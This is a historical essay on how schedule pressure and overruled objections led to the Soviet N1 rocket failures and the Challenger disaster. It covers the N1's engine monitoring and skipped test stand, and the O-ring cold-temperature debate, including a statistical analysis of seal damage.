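The designers relied on a monitoring system called KORD, which Chertok's department developed, to stop one failing engine from destroying the rest. Sensors on each engine measured the pressure in the combustion chamber, the speed of the turbopump that fed it, and the temperature and pressure fluctuations of the gas driving the pump. If a reading went outside its limits, KORD signalled the control system to shut down that engine and the one opposite it.

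KORD took four or five hundredths of a second to react, but on Kuznetsov's test stands, fire sometimes destroyed an oxygen pump and the engine around it in less than one hundredth. Glushko told a commission on the engines that no monitoring system could heal "rotten engines".

KORD could also cause the kind of shared failure it was meant to prevent. A false signal would shut down a healthy engine and the one opposite it, and false signals could appear in several places at once because the units shared a power supply. During ground tests, engineers found interference from the rocket's 1,000-hertz generator. They reduced it with capacitors and thought they had solved the problem, but Chertok writes that they relaxed too early.

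Kuznetsov's engines could be used only once, so nobody could test-fire an engine and then fly it. The factory delivered them in batches of six. A military inspector chose two for firing, and if both passed, the other four went into a rocket without having been fired. If one engine in a batch had a fault that a firing would reveal, there was a two-in-three chance that the inspector would not choose that engine.

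Raykov, an engine specialist in Mishin's bureau, argued with Mishin about this in 1967. Mishin agreed only to recommend firing four engines from each batch of eight, which would still miss a single bad engine in a batch half the time. Every Saturn V engine was fired three times before it flew. Kuznetsov's staff quietly began work on a reusable version of their engine, but it was years away.

### Dates nobody believed

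In 1966 Ustinov asked Mozzhorin for an honest assessment of the N1 at a meeting of senior officials. Mozzhorin showed them year-by-year charts of what the programme needed and what the state could afford. He said that even with full funding from the following year, the N1 could not begin test flights before the end of 1969. He also wanted to spend much more on ground tests, because the missile-makers' habit of launching until the failures stopped would not work with a rocket of this size.

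Ustinov was outraged, and Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences and head of the expert commission on the N1, took his side. Keldysh suggested diverting money from spy satellites and scientific probes. Mozzhorin had another chart ready, which showed that their combined budget would cover only a fifth of the extra money the N1 needed. When Ustinov asked the rocket's builders for their opinion, Mishin's deputy Sergei Okhapkin said they would meet the deadlines if they got help. Barmin later said that he had agreed with Mozzhorin but kept quiet because nobody asked him.

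On 2 February 1967 a secret decree set the N1's first launch for the third quarter of that year. RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet Moon rocket plunges to the ground after a minute in flight* reports that nobody thought the date was realistic even when the decree was signed. The army still acted on the decree, and a military engineering school graduated its cadets two months early to fill vacancies in the N1 launch unit at Tyuratam. By the summer even senior officers there accepted that the rocket would not fly for at least a year, and they let the new graduates go on leave.

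The rocket was not strong enough either. A load-bearing ring in the first stage broke in tests and took about a year to fix. Workers also found snapped steel bolts and cracks under rivets. To get the N1 into the air, the programme replaced its unfinished digital computer with a simpler analogue system and loaded the first rocket with a much lighter payload than a landing would require.

### How the State Commission approved the first launch

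On 27 January 1969, a month after Apollo 8 had orbited the Moon, Keldysh told a meeting of chief designers and officials that they should postpone the Soviet landing to 1972. Ivan Serbin, the Central Committee's overseer of the defence industry, asked who had given Keldysh the right to cancel dates that the Central Committee had signed. Keldysh replied that nobody was cancelling the task, but they needed to look at it soberly. Sergei Afanasyev, the minister in charge of the rocket industry, asked everyone to think about it, and preparations for launch continued.

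Mozzhorin's institute had to estimate the chance that the first flight would succeed. Its specialists used the failure records of thirty Soviet missiles and space rockets. They found that the N1 had barely a 1 per cent chance of completing the whole mission, which was to put an uncrewed spacecraft into orbit around the Moon and bring it back. On the most optimistic assumptions, the chance was 16 per cent.

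Mozzhorin believed that presenting these figures would be political suicide. He told his staff to repeat the calculation, leaving out failures caused by poor quality control or operating mistakes and counting only those caused by previously unknown phenomena. The new estimate was 67 per cent, with a range from 38 to 90.

Unlike the old figure, the new one assumed that no factory or launch crew would make mistakes, although Soviet factories and launch crews had been making them for as long as the institute had kept records. The old figure was also open to criticism, because it was based on other rockets and the N1 might have been better than they were.

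Mozzhorin reported the 67 per cent to the State Commission. After a silence, Nikolai Pilyugin, who was responsible for the flight control system, said that nobody had the right to approve a launch with such a high chance of failure. He therefore proposed that the commission ignore the historical record and rely instead on a personal assurance from each senior manager that his own system would work. Most of the members agreed, as did Mozzhorin, whose institute would no longer share the blame if the launch failed.

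A chief designer could honestly vouch for his own equipment and still know little about how it would work with everyone else's, so these assurances could not replace a test of the complete stage.

The commission met at Tyuratam on 9 February to approve the launch. The rocket's last full tests, just completed in the assembly building, had apparently revealed many unsolved problems. According to RussianSpaceWeb, it was no coincidence that the military officers who ran these tests were not among the people who had to sign the final certificates.

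General Aleksandr Kurushin, who commanded the launch range, still objected to the launch before the commission because of numerous faults in the rocket and the ground equipment. Afanasyev, who was chairing, called a break, during which he, Mishin and a Central Committee official pressured Kurushin and his superiors. Marshal Nikolai Krylov, commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, gave way on condition that the engineers fix everything on Kurushin's list before launch, and Kurushin had to accept this. The N1 left for the launch pad the same day.

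When the crew switched on the rocket's power on the pad, they found many more problems. They worked on the open service tower at 30 degrees below zero, with the launch less than two weeks away. The commission had planned the launch for 18 February, but the crew launched on 21 February, after a final delay caused by low cloud.

### Four flights

| Date | Time of failure | Cause | Main changes afterwards |
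|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | 69 seconds | Fire damaged cables, and KORD shut down every engine | Separate cables, better insulation, protection for KORD's power supply |
| 3 July 1969 | At lift-off | An engine's oxygen pump exploded | Filters and wider clearances in the pumps, fire extinguishers, a block on early engine shutdown |
| 27 June 1971 | About 50 seconds | The rocket rolled out of control | Small steering engines to control roll |
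| 23 November 1972 | 107 seconds | Fire and explosion after the planned shutdown of the six central engines | Reusable engines for the next rocket, which never flew |

On the first flight, KORD wrongly registered a fault in engine 12 a third of a second after lift-off. Small explosive charges had just opened the propellant valves, and the electrical disturbance resembled the signal of a pump spinning too fast. KORD shut down that engine and engine 24 opposite it. The N1 could fly without them and kept climbing. Vibration then broke two thin pipes that carried gas and fuel to pressure sensors. The hot gas ignited the leaking kerosene, and 55 seconds into the flight the tail was on fire. The flames burned through the cable insulation, and current from the generator leaked into KORD's wiring. KORD registered this as a fault in all 28 remaining engines and shut them down. The rocket came down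 52 kilometres away.

Most of the project's leaders were cheerful afterwards, because the rocket had left the ground and the launch pad was intact. But on 29 May Barmin told colleagues that the engines could just as well have stopped fifty seconds earlier and dropped the rocket on his launch site. He wanted the control system to block any engine shutdown for the first 15 to 20 seconds. After some argument, he agreed not to mention this at the State Commission the next day, and the others promised to work on the change, but they did not have it ready for the second rocket. The commission required that rocket to be ready by 3 July, and it was launched that night.

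The oxygen pump of engine 8 exploded a quarter of a second before lift-off. The N1 rose about 200 metres as its engines stopped, until only one was still running, which tipped the rocket over. It fell onto the pad 23 seconds after launch with about 2,500 tonnes of propellant on board. According to Smithsonian magazine, a 400-kilogram tank landed on a roof seven kilometres away. Range staff had moved everyone to safety, and nobody was hurt. Apollo 11 left for the Moon thirteen days later.

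Barmin's block might not have saved the pad, because the explosion had damaged the neighbouring engines and started a fire. KORD commanded only four of the engine shutdowns, and the telemetry did not show why the other engines stopped.

Kuznetsov's team insisted that a loose piece of metal had got into the pump. But two years earlier, engineers had thrown metal shavings and nuts into one of these pumps, and it had kept running normally. Raykov thought that the pump's rotor had shifted and scraped its housing, which is enough to start a fire in pure oxygen. He told only Mishin. If the pumps could explode by themselves, the programme would have to stop flying, and Mishin had approved the engines together with Kuznetsov. The investigators settled on changes that addressed both explanations.

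Krylov, who had given way in February, then signed a letter to Afanasyev criticising the whole method. He wrote that an ordinary missile went through 20 to 60 test flights before it was reliable, and that no one could test-fly a rocket like the N1 that many times. He called for engines and stages that could be tested on the ground and then flown without being taken apart. Chertok and a colleague said they had been asking for the same thing and proposed finally building the first-stage test stand. Okhapkin settled on a compromise, a list of improvements to the existing design. The next two rockets flew without a ground test of the complete first stage.

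Making the changes and rebuilding the site took two years. On the third flight, the exhaust from the thirty engines produced an unexpected twisting force, and the rocket began to roll faster than its control nozzles could correct. This time a 50-second block on shutdown kept the engines running, and the rocket broke up well away from the pad. The fourth N1 failed seconds before its first stage would have finished burning. The control system shut down the six central engines on schedule to reduce the load on the structure, and soon afterwards the tail caught fire and exploded. Investigators disagreed about whether the sudden shutdown had caused a pressure surge that burst the pipes, or whether another pump had failed.

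### What a static firing would have found

Chertok writes that a full-scale stand with the real cables, generator and control system could have revealed much of what went wrong on the first flight. This is convincing. The false reading from engine 12 came from an ordinary step in starting the engines, and engine vibration broke the pipes within half a minute. Both failures would probably have happened on a stand, but tests of individual engines could not show them because they involved how the parts were connected.

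If shutting down the six central engines caused the fourth failure, a full-length test firing would probably have exposed that danger too, because the stand would have reproduced the same flow in the same pipes.

The case that a test stand would have prevented the pump explosion is weaker. Each firing of the stage would have run thirty engines at once, giving a dangerous pump design thirty chances to fail on the stand. But the engines could not be reused, so the stage that flew would not have been the one tested. Testing could therefore have exposed a bad design, but not a defect in a particular engine that was going to fly.

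Of the four failures, the roll is the least likely to have appeared in a ground test, because a stand holds the stage still and changes how exhaust and air move around the base. Ground tests can mislead in other ways, as NASA had learned when frost hid the vibration that broke fuel lines on Apollo 6. A stand might not have given the Soviet Union a working Moon rocket, but it would probably have prevented the first failure and perhaps two more.

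### Cancellation

The last Apollo crew left for the Moon in December 1972, two weeks after the fourth N1 failed. Mishin's bureau kept preparing another N1, which it hoped to launch in 1974. This one had Kuznetsov's new engines, which the factory could test-fire before installing them. In May 1974 the government removed Mishin and gave the bureau to Glushko, who had opposed the N1's engines for more than a decade. He stopped the work at once, and the government formally closed the programme in 1976. Glushko's next heavy rocket, the Energiya, used a powerful new engine he designed, which burned kerosene and liquid oxygen.

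### Time, money and rivals

According to Smithsonian magazine, the Soviets lost the Moon race because of a late start, rivalry between design bureaus and a lack of money, and the late start was perhaps not even the most important of these. All three affected the rocket. Because of the feud with Glushko, the N1 had many small engines built by a newcomer, when it might have had a few large ones built by an expert. The decision to use one launch per expedition, made partly to save money, added six more engines. The defence ministry controlled much of the funding and saw no use for the N1. Its minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told fellow officers in 1965 that the country could not afford to fly to the Moon.

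Money was also Korolev's first reason for giving up the test stand, which he agreed to do in 1962, nearly two years before anyone ordered a Moon landing. By December 1964 the schedule had become a second reason, because a stand would not be ready until two years after the rocket was supposed to fly. The two are hard to separate, since Korolev needed early dates to keep the money coming. He and his colleagues feared that an honest schedule, like an honest budget, would give the government a reason to cancel the project.

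The race does not seem to have been the main obstacle to building the test stand, because the programme still did not build it after the Americans won in July 1969. Another promised date, Lenin's hundredth birthday in April 1970, also passed without a Soviet landing. The programme then had time to build the stand, with nearly two years between its second and third flights. Krylov had asked for better ground testing, and some of the engineers wanted to begin.

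The Central Committee approved the date and Serbin and Ustinov defended it, but Korolev had proposed it and fought to keep it. At least three specific objections reached people who could have acted on them. Voskresensky told Korolev that the first stage needed a test stand, Mozzhorin told Ustinov that the schedule was impossible, and Kurushin told the State Commission that the rocket was not ready.

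The strongest evidence that the deadline defeated an objection is in Voskresensky's case. Korolev admitted that a test stand would be useful but refused it because asking for it would endanger the project, and the estimate he had been given put the first firing in 1968. Kurushin's case is less clear. The commission wanted to launch as soon as possible, but in February 1969 it had no anniversary to meet and no public promise to keep. Mozzhorin had drawn up a plan to hide that the N1 was a Moon rocket. Many of those present had spent their careers finding faults by launching rockets and watching them fail. They may have overruled Kurushin largely because, without a stand, they knew of no other way to find the first stage's faults.

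## The decision to launch Challenger, January 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986. All seven people on board died: Francis Scobee, Michael Smith, Ronald McNair, Ellison Onizuka, Judith Resnik, Gregory Jarvis and Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended waiting for warmer weather because they feared the rubber seals in the joints would not work in the cold.

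The N1's designers never test-fired the complete first stage before it flew, but NASA had recovered boosters from 23 shuttle flights and knew that gas was damaging the seals.

### The flight rate

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap. It had to pay for the orbiters, launch pads and staff however often the shuttle flew, so each flight would cost less if there were more of them. According to the Rogers Commission, one early plan had a launch every week. NASA scaled this back several times, and in 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990. In 1982 President Reagan had made the shuttle the government's main launcher for military and civil missions, and NASA also carried satellites for private companies. A late flight could therefore upset paying customers as well as Congress.

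The shuttle flew nine times in 1985, and NASA scheduled 15 flights for 1986. The commission concluded that nine flights had already strained the system and that NASA probably could not have managed 15. Two outdated simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. Late changes of cargo and crew made preparation harder. Moving one satellite could alter four flights. About two months before the flight that preceded Challenger's, NASA added Congressman Bill Nelson to its crew, and Jarvis, an engineer who had been due to fly on it, moved to Challenger. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield said that without the accident, somebody would soon have had to ask for a delay because a crew was not trained.

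NASA was also short of spare parts because it had put off buying them to save money. It had received only 32,000 of the 50,000 items it needed to support 12 flights a year. To get Challenger ready, workers took 45 parts from other orbiters, which doubled the work and gave them more chances to damage something. At the launch centre, many contractor employees worked 72 hours a week or more.

Most of this did not directly involve the boosters, but the crowded schedule also affected the reviews. Managers held Challenger's flight readiness review on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that flight's boosters and found a damaged seal of the type that would fail on Challenger.

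The clearest evidence that the schedule took priority over a safety measure comes from two shuttle flights planned for May 1986, which never took place. The shuttles were to carry space probes attached to Centaur, an upper stage filled with volatile liquid propellants. If they missed the launch window, the probes would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. NASA had granted several safety waivers for Centaur and had left out improvements planned for a later military version because there was no time to add them. After the accident, it set aside more than $75 million to add them.

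The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed it to launch Challenger. It looked into a rumour that the crew would speak live during the President's State of the Union address, but everyone who would have arranged the link said there was no such plan.

### A joint that opened under pressure

Each booster was a steel tube packed with solid propellant. Thiokol shipped it from Utah in segments, which workers in Florida stacked to form three "field joints" in each booster. At each joint, a rim on the upper segment, the tang, fitted into a groove on the lower one, the clevis. Two rubber O-rings, each 7 millimetres thick, ran around the joint to keep the gas in. Heat-resistant putty filled the space between the rings and the burning propellant.

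The joint was supposed to seal in three steps:

1. As the propellant ignited, gas pressure pushed on the putty, which compressed the air behind it.
2. The compressed air forced the first O-ring, called the primary, into the narrow gap between the tang and the clevis.
3. If the primary failed to seal, the pressure would push the secondary O-ring into its own gap.

The O-rings had to seal the joint in a fraction of a second, because the pressure that pushed them into place also bent the joint and widened the gaps. The commission calculated that the gap in the joint that failed widened by about 0.7 millimetres at the primary O-ring and about 0.4 at the secondary. An O-ring starts out squashed and has to spring back to keep touching the metal as the gap grows, but cold rubber springs back slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared it to pushing a brick, rather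 than a sponge, into a crack.

In early 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart about as fast as the booster joint opened. At 100°F (38°C) the rubber kept contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a real joint, gas pressure would help push the ring into place, so the test could not show the temperature at which a booster would leak. But it did show that on a cold day an O-ring might not regain contact with the metal in the time available.

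NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 mainly because its bid was the cheapest. The company based its joint on the one in the Titan III, a reliable Air Force rocket, but lengthened the tang to make room for a second O-ring. The longer tang bent more easily. Thiokol's engineers expected pressure to close the gap in the joint, but when they filled a motor case with water at one and a half times its working pressure in 1977, the gap opened. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos of complaint for his branch chief to sign, and the commission found no reply to either.

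At first NASA treated the secondary O-ring as a backup. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that it might not seal once the joint had bent, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's own rules required a backup for such a part, so headquarters signed a waiver on 28 March 1983. A shuttle lifted off a week later. Two managers told investigators that NASA had approved the waiver so that this shuttle could fly, but the official who signed it denied any connection to the launch.

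### Damage in flight

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. The first damage appeared on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. By January 1986 engineers had found gas or heat damage in the field joints of seven flights:

| Flight | Date | Joint temperature | Field joints affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | November 1981 | 70°F | 1 |
| 41-B | February 1984 | 57°F | 1 |
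| 41-C | April 1984 | 63°F | 1 |
| 41-D | August 1984 | 70°F | 1 |
| 51-C | January 1985 | 53°F | 2 |
| 61-A | October 1985 | 75°F | 2 |
| 61-C | January 1986 | 58°F | 1 |

Gas damaged the joints in two ways. In the less dangerous kind of damage, a jet of gas came through a hole in the putty and ate into an O-ring that had already sealed. In the other, called blow-by, gas got past the primary O-ring before it sealed and left soot behind the ring. Boisjoly described blow-by as a race between the rubber sealing and the rubber burning away.

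NASA's leak test partly caused the first kind of damage. After assembling a joint, workers pumped air between the two O-rings to check for leaks, and from 1984 they used a higher pressure in the field joints so that the putty could not mask a bad seal. The air also blew holes in the putty. NASA raised the test pressure twice in the nozzle joints, lower on the booster, and the share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12 to 88 per cent. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect and accepted it, because a seal that had never worked was more dangerous than a burned one.

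NASA and Thiokol justified each new flight by calculating how much rubber hot gas could erode from the O-rings in the booster joints. In 1984 Thiokol put the maximum at 0.090 inches, and a test had shown that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095 inches. That left a margin of about 5 per cent. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, could point out that the worst loss in any field joint had been only 0.053 inches.

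Flight 51-C, in January 1985, followed some of Florida's coldest weather. Its seals were at 53°F (12°C), the lowest of any flight until then, and gas had blown past the primary O-rings in two field joints, leaving grease that Boisjoly described as black as coal. At Mulloy's request, Thiokol prepared a full history of the problem for the next flight's reviews, which noted that cold made such leaks more likely. The version for Marshall's managers was 18 pages long, but the version that reached NASA headquarters was a single chart that did not mention temperature.

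### Boisjoly's memo and the launch constraint

In June 1985 Thiokol opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, far more than the supposed maximum, and had begun to erode the secondary O-ring, which held.

On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering. He argued that if the same thing happened in a field joint, the secondary O-ring was as likely to fail as to seal, because it could not respond fast enough as the joint opened. Failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order", with loss of life. He asked for a dedicated team to solve the problem.

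Lund set up a team in August, but only eight to ten engineers really worked on it. In October Boisjoly complained that management was not supporting it. Robert Ebeling, who managed final assembly of the motors, began a report with the word "HELP!" and described constant delays. Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint. He told the commission that he had said so, but not to the right people.

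In August 1985, managers at Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every case of damage to the joint so far. They recommended faster work on a repair but said it was safe to keep flying. Thiokol sent NASA 43 ideas for a better field joint and hoped to try a solution in a test motor early in 1986. Neither Thiokol nor Marshall proposed grounding the shuttle in the meantime.

Mulloy had responded to the nozzle damage in July by imposing a launch constraint, which normally means that a vehicle may not fly until someone resolves a problem or gives good reasons why it will not recur. He then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. Mulloy saw it as an obligation to discuss the damage before every launch and confirm that it stayed within what NASA had seen and tested. But the commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any briefing document for a flight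 readiness review. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, and Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager at Johnson, did not know about the constraint.

By late January 1986 the tracking system no longer listed the launch constraint either. In December, staff at Marshall had asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, drafted a request to close the O-ring problem, although his team was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." His superior, Allan McDonald, signed the letter to NASA. On 23 January, five days before the launch, someone at Marshall recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy said this was a mistake because he had decided to keep it open.

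### The recommendation not to launch

Bad weather and a stuck bolt on the hatch had already delayed Challenger when high winds stopped another attempt on 27 January. NASA rescheduled the launch for 9:38 the next morning. On the afternoon of the 27th, forecasters predicted the temperature would fall as low as 18°F (−8°C) overnight and be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time.

Ebeling called Thiokol's engineers together in Utah and then telephoned McDonald, who was in Florida for the launch. McDonald asked that the engineers, not the programme managers, make the recommendation, and arranged a conference call with NASA. At 5:45 p.m. Florida time, Thiokol told Marshall that the launch should wait at least until noon. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects, thought Aldrich should know. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that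 needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

A second call began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people at three sites. These were the main participants:

| Name | Post | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Mulloy | Booster manager, Marshall | Florida |
| Stanley Reinartz | Shuttle projects manager, Marshall | Florida |
| George Hardy | Deputy director of science and engineering, Marshall | Alabama |
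| Allan McDonald | Director of the booster motor project, Thiokol | Florida |
| Jerald Mason | Senior vice president, Thiokol | Utah |
| Calvin Wiggins | Vice president, space division, Thiokol | Utah |
| Joe Kilminster | Vice president for boosters, Thiokol | Utah |
| Robert Lund | Vice president for engineering, Thiokol | Utah |
| Roger Boisjoly | Seal engineer, Thiokol | Utah |
| Arnold Thompson | Supervisor of motor cases, Thiokol | Utah |

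Nobody had invited a safety or reliability engineer, as the commission later noted.

Boisjoly and Thompson explained that the cold would harden the O-rings and make them slower to seal, so the joint might open before they sealed it. Lund then presented the company's conclusion that Challenger should not launch with the seals below 53°F. Thiokol had taken this limit from flight 51-C. No test had shown that the seals worked at 53°F and failed at 52°F. The engineers meant that what they had seen at 53°F was already bad, and that they did not know what would happen in colder weather.

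NASA's managers questioned this weak point. Someone observed that flight 61-A had also had blow-by, at 75°F, so cold could hardly be the whole explanation. Boisjoly replied that the blow-by on 51-C had been much worse. When they asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get more data since October. Mulloy cited two laboratory tests in which O-rings had sealed at 30°F. He later admitted to the commission that the engineers had used a test device rather than an actual joint.

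Mulloy also objected to the timing, because he thought Thiokol was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch. NASA's launch rules set a minimum air temperature of 31°F but no limit for the joints. He said that a 53°F limit might prevent NASA from launching until April. He could not remember exactly when he had said this, and believed that only people in the room with him in Florida had heard it. His remark about April is the most direct reference to the schedule in the testimony about that evening. He was right that the limit was new, but every earlier launch, including those in winter, would have met it.

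Hardy said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. He later explained that he had meant he was appalled by the company's interpretation of the data. Mulloy asked Kilminster for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch.

About 13 hours before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had identified the part that might fail, how it might fail and the temperature that worried them. No one had raised such a specific objection so soon before any of the earlier disasters.

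### The private discussion at Thiokol

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately. McDonald testified that Thiokol had been directed to reassess its data because NASA did not accept the 53°F limit. Mulloy denied this and said the company had asked for the break itself. Before the break began, McDonald urged his colleagues to consider Hardy's point that the secondary O-ring would be in position to seal if gas got past the primary. Hardy took this as support for launching.

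The discussion in Utah lasted half an hour. Mason began by saying they needed to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from 51-C. Both gave up when they saw they were not getting through. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four vice presidents decided to recommend a launch. They later gave several explanations for changing their minds, including that they could not prove the joint would fail.

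At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. He said that the cold was a concern but the evidence was inconclusive, that the primary O-ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst earlier case and still seal, and that if it did not seal, the secondary would. But the engineers mainly worried that cold O-rings would respond too slowly, and the margin for erosion did not address that. The recommendation also relied on the secondary O-ring, although NASA had officially stopped counting on it in 1982.

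Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke, so the people at Marshall did not learn that the engineers were still opposed. Boisjoly later said he had done all he could, and that managers had the right to hear an engineer out and then decide.

Mulloy and Reinartz had less reason to think everyone agreed, because McDonald was in the room with them. During the break he had challenged their claim that the motor was qualified down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55°F. McDonald called that asinine, because so much propellant would hardly cool even after hours at 100 below zero. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved such a launch.

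Hardy wanted Thiokol's recommendation in writing. McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, said he refused to sign it. Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it to Florida. Mulloy testified that he did not know of anyone asking McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster signed all such documents.

McDonald then gave NASA three reasons to postpone: the cold O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and rough seas that were driving back the ships sent to recover the boosters. The NASA managers told him that the decision was not his concern, but that they would pass on his comments.

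### Who was not told

At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They told him that the recovery ships were heading for shore and that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes. They mentioned the ice briefly but not the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that no launch rule covered the joints and that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved the matter at their own level. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, said that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

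William Lucas, the director of Marshall, knew more than Aldrich. Reinartz and Mulloy had visited his motel room before the second call, and at 5 a.m. they told him Thiokol's concerns had been settled. He knew some people at the company had at first opposed launching below 53°F, and he saw Kilminster's fax. But he was outside the chain of managers who made the launch decision, and he did not tell Aldrich or Moore.

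Aldrich, Moore, the launch director James Thomas and Kennedy's director, Richard Smith, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. McDonald learned at the launch that Reinartz had not passed them on, according to the engineering ethics website Online Ethics Center, and McDonald later alerted the commission to the conference call. Thomas said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The commission also thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known. That is plausible, though after seven deaths the officials could hardly have said they would have launched anyway.

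The same senior managers did hear an objection that morning, about the ice. Workers had left the water running to stop the launch pad's pipes from freezing, and icicles had formed all over the tower. Rockwell, which had built the orbiter, feared that the engines would fling ice against the orbiter's fragile heat-shield tiles. The head of Rockwell's shuttle division was Rocco Petrone, who as a NASA manager had received Thomas Baron's complaints the day before the Apollo fire. From California, he told his staff in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell did not consider it safe to launch.

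At the 9 a.m. meeting, Rockwell's managers said only that they could not assure NASA that it was safe to launch. Aldrich had calculations from two NASA centres showing that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and he decided to go ahead. The ice did not cause the accident, but the commission called the decision questionable and thought that NASA had again seemed to want proof that a launch was dangerous. This makes it a little less certain that Aldrich would have stopped the launch if he had heard about the O-rings.

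### What the temperatures showed

On the evening of 27 January, managers compared the joint temperatures of the seven flights that had suffered damage: 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and warmest flights each had two damaged joints, and the others had one each. On a graph of these flights alone, damage seems unrelated to temperature.

The commission showed that this comparison left out most of the evidence, because the flights without damage also had temperatures. Boosters came back from 23 flights before Challenger, and the commission's table of joint temperatures gives this picture:

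| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 100 per cent |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 | 20 per cent |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 | 11 per cent |

A graph of damaged flights shows only how bad the damage was. To learn how often cold flights were damaged, one also has to count the undamaged cold flights, and there were none.

If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be a random selection from the 23. There are 8,855 ways to choose four flights from 23 and 35 ways to choose four from the seven damaged ones, so the chance that the four coldest flights would all be damaged is 35/8,855, or about 1 in 250.

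This exaggerates the evidence somewhat, because the four flights were chosen after looking at the results. All four also flew after NASA had raised the pressure of the leak test, which itself caused damage. Six of the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure had damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that those six would include all four cold flights would be about 1 in 90, so the pattern is still hard to dismiss as luck.

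Mulloy had some evidence for his position. Thiokol had fired three test motors on the ground at temperatures between 40 and 49°F without damaging a field joint. But those motors lay on their sides, and technicians had smoothed the putty by hand before the firings, which they could not do on a shuttle booster.

Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, carried out a fuller analysis in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They counted how many of the six primary O-rings in the field joints had been damaged on each of the 23 flights, nine in all. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. If p is the probability of damage to one O-ring and T is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their result was:

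ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

In this formula, each 1°F drop in temperature raises the odds of damage by about 12 per cent. The probability of damage to any one O-ring is about 3 per cent at 75°F, 26 per cent at 53°F and 82 per cent at 31°F, the temperature the commission gave for Challenger's joints. The expected number of damaged O-rings at that temperature is about five out of six.

Because every damaged joint had held until then, Dalal and his colleagues also estimated how likely it was that gas would get past a damaged primary O-ring and that the secondary would fail too. By their estimate, the risk of catastrophic failure at 31°F was at least 13 per cent, and waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent.

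These figures are uncertain because the coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer than Challenger, and the same curve may not hold so far outside the data. Thiokol's engineers had made much the same point when they refused to go below 53°F. But a risk of 13 per cent would mean that Challenger was much more likely to survive than not. If it had survived, managers could have cited a successful flight at 31°F the next time an engineer worried about the cold.

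### The launch

Between 7 and 9 a.m. on 28 January, an inspection team on the launch pad measured the surface temperature of the boosters. The left booster was at about 25°F, and the right one was at about 8°F (−13°C) near its lower end. The team did not report these readings because no launch rule covered surface temperatures. NASA launched Challenger at 11:38 a.m., two hours late, when the air had warmed to 36°F.

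Cameras recorded smoke at the lowest field joint of the right booster 0.678 seconds after ignition. The smoke soon stopped. The shuttle climbed through changing winds that shook it more than expected, though the forces stayed well within its design limits. At 58 seconds, a flame appeared at the same joint.

The flame burned into the external tank, which held liquid hydrogen and oxygen for the orbiter's engines. Hydrogen escaped, and the pressure in the engines' fuel supply began to fall 72.6 seconds after launch. The tank broke up, and the force of the air tore the orbiter apart. The crew cabin stayed in one piece until it hit the sea. Both boosters flew on until a safety officer destroyed them by radio at 110 seconds.

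Salvage crews recovered both sides of the joint, which had large holes burned through the steel where the smoke and flame had appeared. The commission ruled out sabotage, the engines, the tank and the cargo as causes, and concluded that the seals in this joint had failed.

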